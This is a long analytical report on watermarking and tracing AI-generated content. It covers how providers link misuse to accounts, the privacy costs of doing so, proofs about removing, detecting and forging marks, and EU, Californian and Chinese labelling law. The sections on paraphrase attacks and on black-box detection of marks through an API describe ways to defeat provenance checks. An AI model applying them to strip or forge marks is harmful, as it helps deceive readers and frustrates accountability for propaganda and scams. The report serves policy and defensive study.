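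A false trace can implicate someone who has never seen the content, whereas a wrongly flagged essay or article was at least submitted by the person accused. A user who only asked the chatbot for a recipe could have their account closed for spreading propaganda. The consequences can go beyond losing an account, since OpenAI passed information on both October campaigns to the authorities.

A correct trace identifies an account, but not necessarily the person who used it. Colleagues may share a login, or someone may steal it. A business that builds on a provider's API may have thousands of customers behind one account, and only the business can tell which of them made a request. Someone might also forge another user's mark to frame them, so a provider has to rule out forgery before treating a mark as proof. OpenAI had the prompts and internal reports of the Iranian campaign's operators and knew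 their working language, but it could not determine who was behind the campaign, only that the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire.

Stored outputs are easier to check than user-specific marks. A reviewer, a judge or the accused can compare the stored record with the article and check the dates. A user-specific mark gives a p-value, which the accused cannot check without the provider's help. It would be sensible to treat a mark as a reason to investigate an account, but not as sufficient grounds for punishing its owner. However, a provider that has kept no records may have no other evidence.

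### What each route costs in privacy

To trace a few offenders through stored outputs, a provider has to keep what all its users received, including medical advice and love letters. Storing only embeddings and fingerprints can reduce the harm of a leak, but anyone who obtains them can still test a guess about what a user received. For example, someone who suspects a colleague of asking a chatbot for a particular resignation letter could compute the letter's embedding and check which account it matches.

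Deleting old records limits the damage they can do, but it also limits how far back a provider can trace content. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025. If the company had deleted its records after 30 days, it could not have traced that article a year later.

A user-specific mark requires no archive of conversations, but the identifier stays in any marked text the user publishes. If a nurse uses the same chatbot to polish an anonymous post about a dangerous hospital and a signed article on another subject, anyone who holds the keys can tell that both came from one account, and so connect the post to the nurse's name. The provider can destroy old keys, just as it can delete old records, but any copy of them will still work on marked text already in circulation, including the post, which the nurse cannot withdraw.

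Searching logs seems less intrusive than user-specific marks if a provider already keeps logs for a limited time, because it adds no identifier to anyone's writing. If a provider has promised to keep no logs, user-specific marks would bring back much of the tracing that its users chose it to avoid.

### Why a banned account is a weak penalty

An offender who thinks about the risk has to consider four chances. The content has to surface and reach the provider, the provider has to recognise it, it has to trace it to an account, and it has to impose a penalty. Each chance depends on the step before, so

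P(penalty) = P(surfaces) × P(recognised) × P(traced) × P(penalised).

In an example with invented numbers, an operator places articles under false names. One article in five reaches the provider, which recognises 60% of those, traces half of the ones it recognises and acts on 80% of the traces. The chance of a penalty is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4.8% per article. If the penalty is a ban, and a new account costs $50 in fees and time, the operator loses an average of $2.40 per article.

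| Invented case | Chance of a penalty per article | Cost of the penalty | Expected cost per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, with the chances above | 4.8% | $50 | $2.40 |
| Ban, with perfect recognition and tracing | 16% | $50 | $8 |
| Chances as above, and the penalty also ruins the false identity | 4.8% | $5,000 | $240 |

Even perfect technology hardly changes the result, because most articles never reach the provider and the penalty is so small. Repeated publishing doesn't help the provider much either. If an account produces 100 articles and each carries an independent 4.8% risk of losing the account, the operator has a more than 99% chance of losing it eventually. But the loss is only $50, or 50 cents per article.

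A ban can hurt an ordinary customer much more than it hurts someone who runs propaganda campaigns. A freelancer may lose years of saved work and the tool they earn their living with, so the threat of a ban probably deters the people least likely to run such a campaign.

Operators do come back after bans. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes the return of an operation, probably from Russia, that was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's June 2025 report of the same title lists the Iranian network STORM-2035 as a repeat offender. In the latest Iranian case, Iran Journal reports that OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August 2026, but the newest article it found is from October. The operators may have stockpiled finished articles or moved to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*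 (2026) notes that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work.

A provider could make bans harder to evade by asking for proof of identity or by blocking the payment card along with the account. Both measures burden honest users, and a state agency or a commercial influence firm can get around them with borrowed identities. Sharing details of banned groups with other providers might do more, since it would make switching harder, but it would not stop those groups from using open-weight models.

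Exposure probably hurts an influence campaign more than a ban does. The Iranian operators took over a year to get nearly 100 articles published under seven names, and editors can now look those names up. The Middle East Monitor has taken down its pages for the invented authors, but the posts on the American site Daily Kos were still online when NPR reported on the campaign.

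## What has been proved about removing, noticing and forging marks

Tests against known attacks can't show how well a mark will resist removal or forgery, because an attacker may try something new. Cryptographers have therefore tried to prove what a mark can withstand from any attacker with limited computing time. The proofs depend on assumptions, and most marks in use today don't have the properties that cryptographers have proved possible.

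### The impossibility theorem

The best-known result is negative. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a mark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the content. A weak mark resists only a specified set of changes, such as replacing a few words. They proved that strong marks are impossible against an attacker who can do two things:

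- The attacker can judge quality, meaning they can tell whether a new version answers the original prompt as well as the marked one did.
- The attacker can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. A long enough series of these changes must be able to lead from any good answer to any other.

The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of which marking method the provider uses. The theorem also holds when the detector has access to the user's prompt, which a no-box provider does not have.

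The proof relies on the low false positive rate that every useful mark must have. If a detector rarely flags unmarked content, it can flag only a small share of all the good answers to a prompt. An attacker who changes the marked answer enough times, keeping it good at each step, reaches an answer that is independent of the key, which the detector flags no more often than unmarked content. In the simplest version of the theorem, the attacker defeats a mark with a 10% false positive rate about 45% of the time. A version with stronger assumptions raises this to nearly 90%, the maximum, since the detector flags 10% of unmarked answers anyway.

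The theorem guarantees that the attacker's output will be as good as the original, but its wording and meaning may differ. A cheating student, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes a different argument. The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but a provider can't mark that answer either.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on text from Llama 2 and on images. The average score of a green-list mark fell from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, and two other text marks became about as weak. The average p-value for Stable Signature, an image mark, rose from 0.000006 to 0.059. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the marked texts to the altered ones. The model that altered the texts was far weaker than Llama 2. When that model wrote whole texts by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama 2's version in all 40 comparisons.

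### Who needs to remove a mark

The theorem matters mainly for people who can recognise good work but have no unmarked model that produces it, since anyone with an equally good unmarked model can use that instead. Zhang and colleagues think this situation is realistic because checking an answer is usually easier than writing one, and the marked model can do the checking itself. A provider that monitors requests might notice a customer asking for grades on hundreds of nearly identical drafts, but a no-box provider would not.

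For a lot of text misuse, this group is probably small. Open-weight models write scam messages and propaganda posts well enough that an offender can use one and have no mark to remove. The theorem is more relevant where the best marked models are clearly better than anything a user can run at home.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, questioned both assumptions. They attacked three text marks and then asked language models which of two starting texts each altered text came from. If the changes had led to an independent answer, the models would have been right half the time. Together, the models were right in all 4,555 tests, even after hundreds of changes. The automatic judges of quality were also unreliable. The best scored 77% against human verdicts on F1, a common accuracy measure. On average the attacks removed the mark in 26% of cases, but only in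 about 10% when counting just those where people confirmed that the quality was intact.

The first finding is weaker evidence against the theorem than it seems, because a text can lose its mark and still keep its subject and the order of its arguments, which are enough to identify where it came from. The removal rates are better evidence, but they apply to only one family of attacks. In the WaterPark comparison, a single rewrite by ChatGPT damaged the marks far more. Automatic judges have probably also improved since 2025, as Zhang and colleagues expected.

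None of this helps a student who pastes in an essay unchanged or a spammer who posts thousands of unedited replies. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak marks are useful against both, and for keeping generated text out of training data.

### Marks that nobody can notice

Providers also worry that a mark will make their model worse. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, dealt with this by defining a mark that nobody without the key can notice. Imagine an observer who can send any prompts to the original model and to a second model, which is either another copy of the original or the marked version. The observer can choose each prompt after reading the earlier answers, and finally guesses whether the second model is marked. The mark is undetectable if, for every efficient observer,

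|P(guesses "marked" when it is marked) − P(guesses "marked" when it is not)| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any power of λ. An observer is efficient if their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ.

This definition protects quality because any measurable loss would reveal the mark. If the marked model wrote slightly worse code, an observer could tell it from the unmarked model by running enough programs from each and comparing how many worked. The same reasoning applies to any measure of quality that a computer can calculate efficiently, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Tests like the one that Nemecek and colleagues ran on SynthID-Text cover only the measures the testers chose. Zhao and colleagues call undetectability the most powerful quality guarantee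 and note that image marks can have it too.

Christ and colleagues proved that such marks exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on these functions. In their method, the software writes the opening of each answer with ordinary random numbers. Once the opening includes enough random choices that it will practically never recur, the software combines it with the key to generate the random numbers for the rest. Different answers therefore practically never share the same numbers, whereas Aaronson's scheme reuses them whenever the same four tokens recur. The detector tries every possible opening until one fits.

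The total entropy that the detector needs grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long can have half the entropy per token and still be detected. Christ and colleagues also proved that no undetectable scheme can mark answers with very little entropy. A user with unusually strong access to the model can always remove an undetectable mark, using a number of queries proportional to the text's length.

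### Noticing practical marks through an API

The marks that companies use have weaker guarantees. Even distortion-free sampling can leave patterns across many answers. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (ICLR 2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested whether an ordinary customer could notice a mark, using only prompts and the text of the answers. They easily detected seven variants of three types of mark on open models.

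A green-list mark shows up when the model has to pick a word from a short list. Changing an irrelevant digit just before the choice hardly affects an unmarked model, but it gives a marked model a new green list and so a new favourite. A second type of mark draws on one long, fixed list of secret numbers and starts each answer at a random place in it. This limits how many different answers a prompt can get. With *n* starting places, *q* requests produce on average

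*n*(1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*q*)

different answers. With 256 starting places, 1,000 requests yield about 251 different answers, while an unmarked model asked for a long story would give 1,000. The third type switches the mark off when a context has occurred before, so Gloaguen and colleagues compared the model's choices in new and repeated contexts.

SynthID-Text, as published, isn't undetectable in the cryptographic sense either. A patient observer could see a word's probability jump when the four tokens before it change. Google's experiment with Gemini is good evidence that users don't mind the mark, but it doesn't prove that nobody could find it.

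If a mark is noticeable, an outside auditor doesn't need the key or the company's help to check whether the company marks its text. Gloaguen and colleagues showed that their tests for such marks could run on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro at very little cost. People without access to the provider's detector have no other way to check, so if the mark were undetectable, they would have to take the provider's word for it. But a test that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the text is unmarked, because the provider may use a kind of mark that the test doesn't look for.

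Gloaguen and colleagues warn that learning which mark a model uses can help people remove or forge it. People who paraphrase text to remove a mark don't need to know which one it is, so preventing forgery is the better reason to keep that information secret.

### Codes that look random

Christ, Gunn and Zamir's mark is undetectable but fragile, because the detector needs long stretches of unchanged text. A mark that survives editing needs redundancy, so that some of the signal remains when the rest is lost. But redundancy is a pattern, and an undetectable mark must have no visible pattern. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, solved this problem with a pseudorandom code. Like any error-correcting code, it adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can cope with errors, but the redundancy looks like noise to anyone without the key.

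In a six-bit example, the key consists of two secret checks. Bits 1, 4 and 6 must contain an even number of ones, and so must bits 2, 3 and 6. The string 101001 passes both checks, while a random string passes each with probability one half. If an editor flips bit 3 of 101001, the string fails the second check but still passes the first, so some evidence of the mark survives.

A real code has many more bits and checks, and the detector counts how many checks hold. If an editor flips each bit with probability *p*, a check on *t* bits still holds with probability

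1/2 + (1 − 2*p*)^*t*/2.

The table shows what this means for a detector with 1,000 checks, if the checks behave independently.

| Bits flipped | Three-bit checks that hold | Standard deviations above chance | Ten-bit checks that hold | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 31.6 | 100% | 31.6 |
| 10% | 75.6% | 16.2 | 55.4% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 60.8% | 6.8 | 50.3% | 0.2 |
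| 30% | 53.2% | 2.0 | 50.0% | 0.0 |

Short checks survive editing much better, but they are easier to find. A string of 1,000 bits has only 166 million possible three-bit checks, which an attacker with many marked texts could try one by one, but more than 10²³ possible ten-bit checks. Christ and Gunn let the size of the checks grow slowly with the length of the code, and the software also flips some bits itself to hide the pattern.

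To mark a text, the software uses the code's bits in place of ordinary random ones when it chooses words. If two words are equally likely, the bit decides between them. If the odds are 80 to 20, the choice agrees with the bit only 70% of the time, so 30% of the bits are wrong before anyone edits the text. Predictable text therefore uses up much of the code's tolerance for errors. Each answer gets a fresh codeword, so comparing answers reveals nothing.

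Christ and Gunn proved that the mark can survive random substitutions at any fixed rate below 50%, provided that the text is long enough and has enough entropy. If the text also repeats few words, the mark can survive random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%. Deletions are harder to handle because they shift everything that follows. The code therefore stores each bit as the majority value of a block, which usually stays the same when the block's edges move a little. This lets the mark survive the inserted-character trick that worried OpenAI in 2024, if the characters are inserted at random places.

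The proof that the code looks random assumes that certain problems about noisy equations are hard to solve. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that one of these assumptions was false for the numbers used in an earlier version of the paper. Christ and Gunn repaired the proof by changing the numbers, and also corrected a mistake in the argument for robustness. Neither error invalidated the idea, but a provider that adopts such a code would rely on assumptions newer and less tested than those behind ordinary encryption.

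It is also easier to make a mark that survives random edits than one that survives edits chosen by an attacker. According to *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), an attacker may collect many marked answers or query the detector before editing, and resisting such an attacker requires a code with stronger properties. The paper also reports that every robust, undetectable mark needs some form of pseudorandom code. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) presents new codes for text with insertions, deletions and substitutions, but describes the theory for such edits as "far from satisfactory".

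These are all weak marks in Zhang and colleagues' terms, so they don't contradict the impossibility theorem. The proofs don't cover the text marks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have described, which work differently.

### Forged marks and changed meaning

Someone who has studied a provider's marked texts may still be able to forge the mark on another text, for example to make the provider look responsible for a threat, even if the detector has a low false positive rate. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, call a mark unforgeable if no efficient attacker can produce a text that tests positive but is far from every marked text the attacker has received. The attacker may request any number of marked texts and use the detector.

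The definition of forgery includes the word "far" to allow for robustness. Suppose a chatbot writes a 400-token report of a trial that includes "The court found the minister innocent", and somebody changes "innocent" to "guilty". A mark that survives light editing must survive this edit, since 399 of the 400 tokens are the same. The detector correctly finds that the text is close to the model's output, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the model accused the minister. A stricter definition that counted every changed text as a forgery would rule out robustness.

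No threshold for closeness can fix this, because changing one word can reverse an article's meaning, while changing fifty may only improve its style. A provider that publicly confirms its mark should therefore say that its model produced some version of the text, not that the model wrote every sentence.

### Public checking without the power to forge

Most text marks use the same key to place the mark and to test for it. If a provider published that key, anyone could check texts for the mark but could also forge it. Digital signatures, which Content Credentials already use, avoid this problem because the public key that verifies a signature doesn't help anyone make new ones.

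Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide a signature in the text itself:

1. The model writes a first passage in the ordinary way.
2. The software computes a short digest of the passage, signs it with the private key, and adds redundancy to the signature.
3. It hides the resulting bits in the text that follows, one bit per block of tokens. If a block doesn't give the right bit when put through a public formula, the model writes the block again.

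Anyone with the public key can read the bits and check whether the signature matches the first passage. They don't have to send the text to the provider or trust its answer, which matters if the provider is accused in court.

Fairoze and colleagues proved that, if the signature scheme is secure, a forger can't get a positive result without copying a long run of tokens from a genuinely marked text. They also proved that people without the public key can't notice the mark, as long as each block of text has enough entropy. Redundancy in the mark lets the method tolerate a limited number of predictable blocks. They built the system and report that its behavior matched the proofs.

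The mark needs a long text. If the signature takes 400 bits, including redundancy, and each bit takes five tokens, the mark takes 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, which is too long for social media posts and most emails. The detector is also guaranteed to work only if a long enough stretch of text stays exactly as the model wrote it, so an editor can destroy the mark by changing a word here and there throughout an article. Christ and Gunn suggest combining a public detector that cannot be fooled with a private one that tolerates edits. The provider could then recognise an edited text, but outsiders would have to trust the provider's result.

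Marks on pictures need to be more robust, because people often crop and compress pictures. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that an image mark can be both robust and publicly checkable if three components exist. Two are familiar: a secure signature and an ordinary image mark with enough capacity. The third is an embedding, a short description of the picture, that stays the same through ordinary edits and that a forger can't match with a different picture. The provider would sign the embedding and hide the embedding and its signature in the image.

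Capacity is one difficulty, because a common type of digital signature takes 512 bits and SynthID-O carries only 136. The embedding is a bigger difficulty. *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, concludes that current machine learning can't supply embeddings that are robust enough, so nobody can yet build the mark that the theorem describes.

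Content Credentials, a system already in wide use, let the public check a file's record without being able to forge one, but only while the record stays attached to it.

### Signatures that tolerate edits

An ordinary signature fails if a single letter of the signed text changes. Lin and colleagues designed a robust signature, which still verifies when the text is close to the signed one and which nobody can forge for a text far from it. They built it from an ordinary signature and a digest that lets a checker tell whether another text is close to the one digested, whereas a normal digest changes completely if one letter does. The provider signs the digest and hides it in the model's output, much as Fairoze and colleagues hide theirs.

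The method can also recover what the model originally wrote. Given the edited report of the trial, the detector would return the original passage with the word "innocent" in it. This is the best answer so far to the problem of changed meaning, because anyone can compare the two versions and decide who is responsible for the difference. The provider can recover the passage even if it keeps no logs, but the passage doesn't reveal which account requested it.

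A teacher could use the same feature to see what a student had copied and how much they had reworked it. Lin and colleagues also want to protect honest writers who read a lot of model output and pick up its phrasing. These writers' text may depend on the key, so the usual false positive guarantee doesn't cover it, but unforgeability does as long as the text isn't close to a marked one.

Lin and colleagues proved that their mark is undetectable, robust, unforgeable and able to recover the original, but only for substitutions. The proof covers changing "innocent" to "guilty", but it doesn't cover an ordinary paraphrase that merges two sentences, or deleting the word "not", which shifts every later word by one place.

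## Laws that require marks: the European Union, California and China

In 2024 OpenAI could choose whether to mark ChatGPT's text, and it chose not to. Providers now have less choice, because China has required labels on generated content since 1 September 2025, and duties to mark content took effect in the European Union and California on 2 August 2026. These laws require providers, and in some cases users and platforms, to disclose that content is artificial, but they don't require a provider to find out who misused its model.

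### Who must mark output under European law

The EU's rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, give the most detailed account of what the article requires. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

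Article 50(2) applies to the provider of any AI system that generates or alters images, audio, video or text. The provider must mark the output in a form that software can read and make sure that people can detect the mark, so a company that adds a watermark but gives nobody a way to check for it breaks the rule. Companies outside the EU have the same duty if people use their system's output in the EU, but incidental or unauthorised use there does not by itself create the duty for a company that doesn't offer its system in the EU.

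The marks and the detector together must have four qualities:

- Effectiveness: people can use the detector to recognise the provider's output.
- Reliability: the detector is accurate on unaltered content of every kind the system makes.
- Robustness: the detector stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperability: detection works across different providers' systems and marking methods.

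The provider has to achieve all this only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. If a method exists and works for that kind of content, a provider can't call it infeasible merely because it lacks the money or skill to use it. But no provider has to use a method that is still experimental, so the law does not currently require the pseudorandom codes or robust signatures that cryptographers have designed.

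Without this qualifier, the law would require the impossible, since Zhang and colleagues proved that no mark can withstand every attack. The qualifier also makes the duty hard to enforce in borderline cases, because the Commission has set no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. For example, OpenAI's text mark rarely survives when someone replaces a quarter of the words. A regulator who thought this too weak would have to show that a better method was available.

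### What providers may leave unmarked

Providers don't have to mark standard edits, or any other change that doesn't substantially alter the user's material. The European Commission's examples include correcting grammar, removing red-eye from a photograph and colourising a black-and-white picture. Summaries, face replacements and rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning do need a mark. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt.

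Translation counts as a minor alteration, so the company that runs a translation tool has no duty to mark its output. This helps a press officer who uses a chatbot to translate a release, but it also leaves a gap, because translating a marked text removes the mark and the company does not have to add a new one.

The guidelines also exclude source code, including programmers' comments. Article 50 therefore does not require Anthropic or anyone else to mark code, although users argued fiercely about watermarks in Claude's code. The rule also does not cover single words, captions, messages that pass only between machines, or some technical documents that never leave a company.

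### Who must disclose a deepfake

Someone scrolling past a video won't notice a hidden mark, so Article 50(4) also requires "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, to tell the audience when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. The provider's hidden mark doesn't meet this requirement, because people must be able to see or hear the label without special software.

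The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, so an invented but believable politician can count. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count, because nobody would take it for real. Content can be a deepfake even if its maker didn't mean to deceive anyone. Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in obvious satire, art and fiction, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

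Deployers must also label generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception suits newspapers, but it could also cover a propagandist's article that an unsuspecting editor checked and accepted, as happened with the columns by "Ervin B. Hoskins".

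The exemption that matters most for misuse covers private individuals. According to the Commission, people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media have no duty to disclose them. Its May draft denied the exemption to anyone who made a deepfake public, according to a passage quoted by the blog Ravinote (2026). Under the final text, a private person in France who made the fake picture of Mitch McConnell and posted it would not have had to label it. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts would, because the Commission treats that as professional activity. The provider must still mark deepfakes made for private use, such as one for a family Christmas card.

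Social networks are not deployers when they only carry what other people post. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and help users see them, but Article 50 does not require it. The largest platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks such as election disinformation, and reading marks is one way to do that.

### Dates and fines

The EU changed the timetable shortly before the rules began. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* gives the dates on which the European Parliament and the Council approved the amending law, the Digital Omnibus, as 16 and 29 June 2026. It was in force by 29 July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out the result for marking:

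- Providers of systems that entered the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day.
- Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026.

Some guides still give a later end date for the transition. The law firm CMS, for instance, describes a version that would have lasted until 2 February 2027. The extension covered only the marking duty, so deployers have had to label deepfakes since 2 August. Nobody has to mark output from before that date, so a very large stock of unmarked pictures and text remains in circulation.

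A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. National authorities enforce the rules, but the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain to the authorities.

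### What signatories of the code promise

The Act doesn't specify a marking method, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code drafted by six independent experts, does. A provider that signs the code can show that it complies with Article 50 by fulfilling its commitments under the code. A provider that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 50, but it has to explain how its own measures do so and can expect more questions from regulators.

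| Subject | Promises that bind signatories | Optional measures |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | A signed record that the content is AI-generated or altered, if the file format can hold one | The names of the company, system and model, and the type of edit |
| Watermark | A hidden mark in images, audio, video and all but very short text | Marking built into the model itself |
| Stored outputs | None | Fingerprints or logs, but only as a supplement |
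| Detector | Free access and results that people can understand | A passive detector for output that has lost its mark |
| Removal | Terms of use that forbid stripping metadata, and no sale of removal tools | Preserving metadata on a signatory's own social network or search engine |
| Visible labels | None for providers | A button that lets users add one |
| Testing | Tests before launch and regularly afterwards | Outside experts and simulated attacks |

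#### Metadata and watermarks

Under the code, most images, recordings, videos and documents need both signed metadata and a watermark, because the drafters judged that neither was enough alone. The code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that only C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, meets its description. Text in a chat window or on a web page can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark.

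A text needs no watermark if it is shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The drafters regard that as the shortest length at which current methods are even basically reliable. The threshold is technically sensible, since a simple detector for SynthID-Text missed most marked answers of that length. But it exempts most social media comments, text messages and short scam emails. Even a provider that fully complied with the code would have given mostly unmarked text to the Iranian operators who used ChatGPT to write batches of hostile comments.

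Signatories must also test whether their marks survive ordinary processing. For text, the code's examples include swapping words, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. Existing text marks do badly on all three. This isn't necessarily a breach, because signatories promise robustness only as far as is technically feasible. The code sets no minimum score, and companies use their own tests until the AI Office endorses a common one.

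#### Logs and fingerprints

A provider may keep logs of text or fingerprints of images to help recognise its output. If it does so under the code, it may record only outputs, not prompts, and must let users control what the provider records and how long it keeps the records. These limits protect ordinary users well, but they make the logs a poor tool against misuse, because an offender can use the same controls. The drafters add that this part of the code creates no general commitment to monitor or keep prompts. A provider that wants to keep records for investigating abuse needs a different legal basis.

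#### Detectors

Detectors must be free, although a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free and unlimited access. The public must be able to check any system output it may see, except text in chat windows and on web pages. Signatories may restrict watermark detectors for such text to verified experts until the technology improves, which allows Anthropic and OpenAI to keep theirs closed to most people.

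Two smaller promises would help someone who has to prove where a file came from. The detector must report whether its result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, it must also provide a signed result that records the time and identifies the file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. A journalist could then show which file the provider's detector had tested.

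The signatory may use what people upload only to look for marks and for limited purposes such as preventing abuse of the detector, and must delete it immediately afterwards. This seems to rule out using the detector to find leads on misuse. If a fact-checker uploads a deepfake and gets a positive result, they would have to report it separately before the provider could keep the file and search for the account behind it.

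By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make it easier to find the right detector. They can offer a common interface that passes a query to several providers, add a "signpost" to the content (a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use), or build a shared detector that any signatory may join. IPTC describes fact-checkers having to upload each picture to one provider's system after another, so making the right detector easier to find could save them a lot of work even if no detector became more accurate.

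### The gap for open-weight models

The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from Article 50, so the output of a complete image generator released under an open licence must still be marked. However, Article 50 applies to AI systems, meaning products that people can use, and not directly to the models inside them. A company that publishes only a model's parameters therefore has no duty under Article 50 to mark anything, though the European Commission encourages it to build a mark in.

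An early draft of the code suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the parameters during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final code only encourages signatories that make models to put watermarking into them. Providers must also forbid the removal of metadata marks in their terms, but for open-licence releases it is enough to tell users in the documentation that removing them is bad practice.

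The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) had asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models in its comments on the second draft, and it was right that the rules had a gap there. With present methods, a stronger rule would probably have had limited effect, because fine-tuning removes most marks stored in a model's parameters. A duty to mark the parameters would mainly have covered people who run a downloaded model unchanged. That is probably a large group, so the drafters did give up some coverage by not imposing the duty.

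### Who signed and who did not

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 had by 18 November (European Commission, 2026). Only 103 of the 266 had signed the part for providers, which commits them to marking output. The other part concerns visible labels, and its 219 signatories include Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania.

Signatories of the provider part include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image models. The November list does not include xAI, Midjourney, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, ByteDance or ElevenLabs. Several of these companies make popular tools for generating images, video or voices, the kinds of content used in deepfakes.

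A company's missing signature is weak evidence that it doesn't mark its output. Adobe helped to found the project behind Content Credentials, and Google has announced that its public detector will recognise Apple's marks. All of these companies must obey Article 50 for systems they offer in the EU. Without their signatures, the public loses a published set of promises against which to judge them.

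### Disclosure rules and misuse rules

Whether a deepfake is properly marked does not determine whether its content is illegal or harmful. The European Commission tells platforms not to let a label influence how they decide whether content is illegal. If someone reports a picture as child sexual abuse material, the platform must judge the picture itself, regardless of its metadata.

European law bans some AI systems outright, even if their output is labelled. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes a ban that began on 2 December 2026, the day the transition period for marking ended. It covers systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum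 for failing to mark.

In the Commission's reading of Article 50, marks are meant to show how content was made, not who made it, and information about the creator should not be processed for marking and detection. A provider that wanted to trace misuse to users by putting account numbers into its watermarks, or by giving each customer a separate key, would therefore need a justification outside Article 50.

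### California's detector and platform rules

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in the state. It was to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a second law, AB 853, moved the date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies.

California's law requires a covered provider to offer the public a free detector for images, video and audio. People must be able to upload a file or give a web address, and other software must be able to use the detector. The detector must show any information it finds about the system that made the content, but must not reveal personal information about the user. The law doesn't require a provider to recognise other companies' marks. Google's SynthID Detector is one example of a public detector.

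The provider must also put a hidden disclosure in its images, video and audio. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Most of these details are optional under the European code. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. The provider must also let users add a visible label.

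SB 942 does not cover text, so California avoids the weakest marking technology and disputes over accusations against writers, but the law also misses generated articles, reviews and scam messages. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a single violation that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million. For the largest AI companies, this is far less of a threat than a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover.

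AB 853 extends the rules in stages:

- From 1 January 2027, social networks, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data in a recognised standard format, tell users when it shows that content is generated, and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip it out, where keeping it is technically feasible.
- From the same date, websites that offer generative systems or their parameters for download must not knowingly host one that doesn't place the required disclosures.
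- From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must let users add signed information to what they capture, and switch this on by default where feasible.

The EU has no equivalent to the rule for download sites, which addresses the open-weight problem. But a site that hosts thousands of models can't easily test them all, and the word "knowingly" may mean it doesn't have to. Users can also download a compliant system and then remove its mark.

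The platform rule covers only marks that follow recognised standards. Content Credentials clearly qualify, but a proprietary watermark that only its owner's detector can read probably doesn't. If so, a platform would have to show the signed record on an original file but could ignore the SynthID mark in a screenshot of the same picture, and the McConnell fake circulated as screenshots.

### China's visible and hidden labels

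China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a compulsory technical standard. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with three other government bodies. The measures require two kinds of label.

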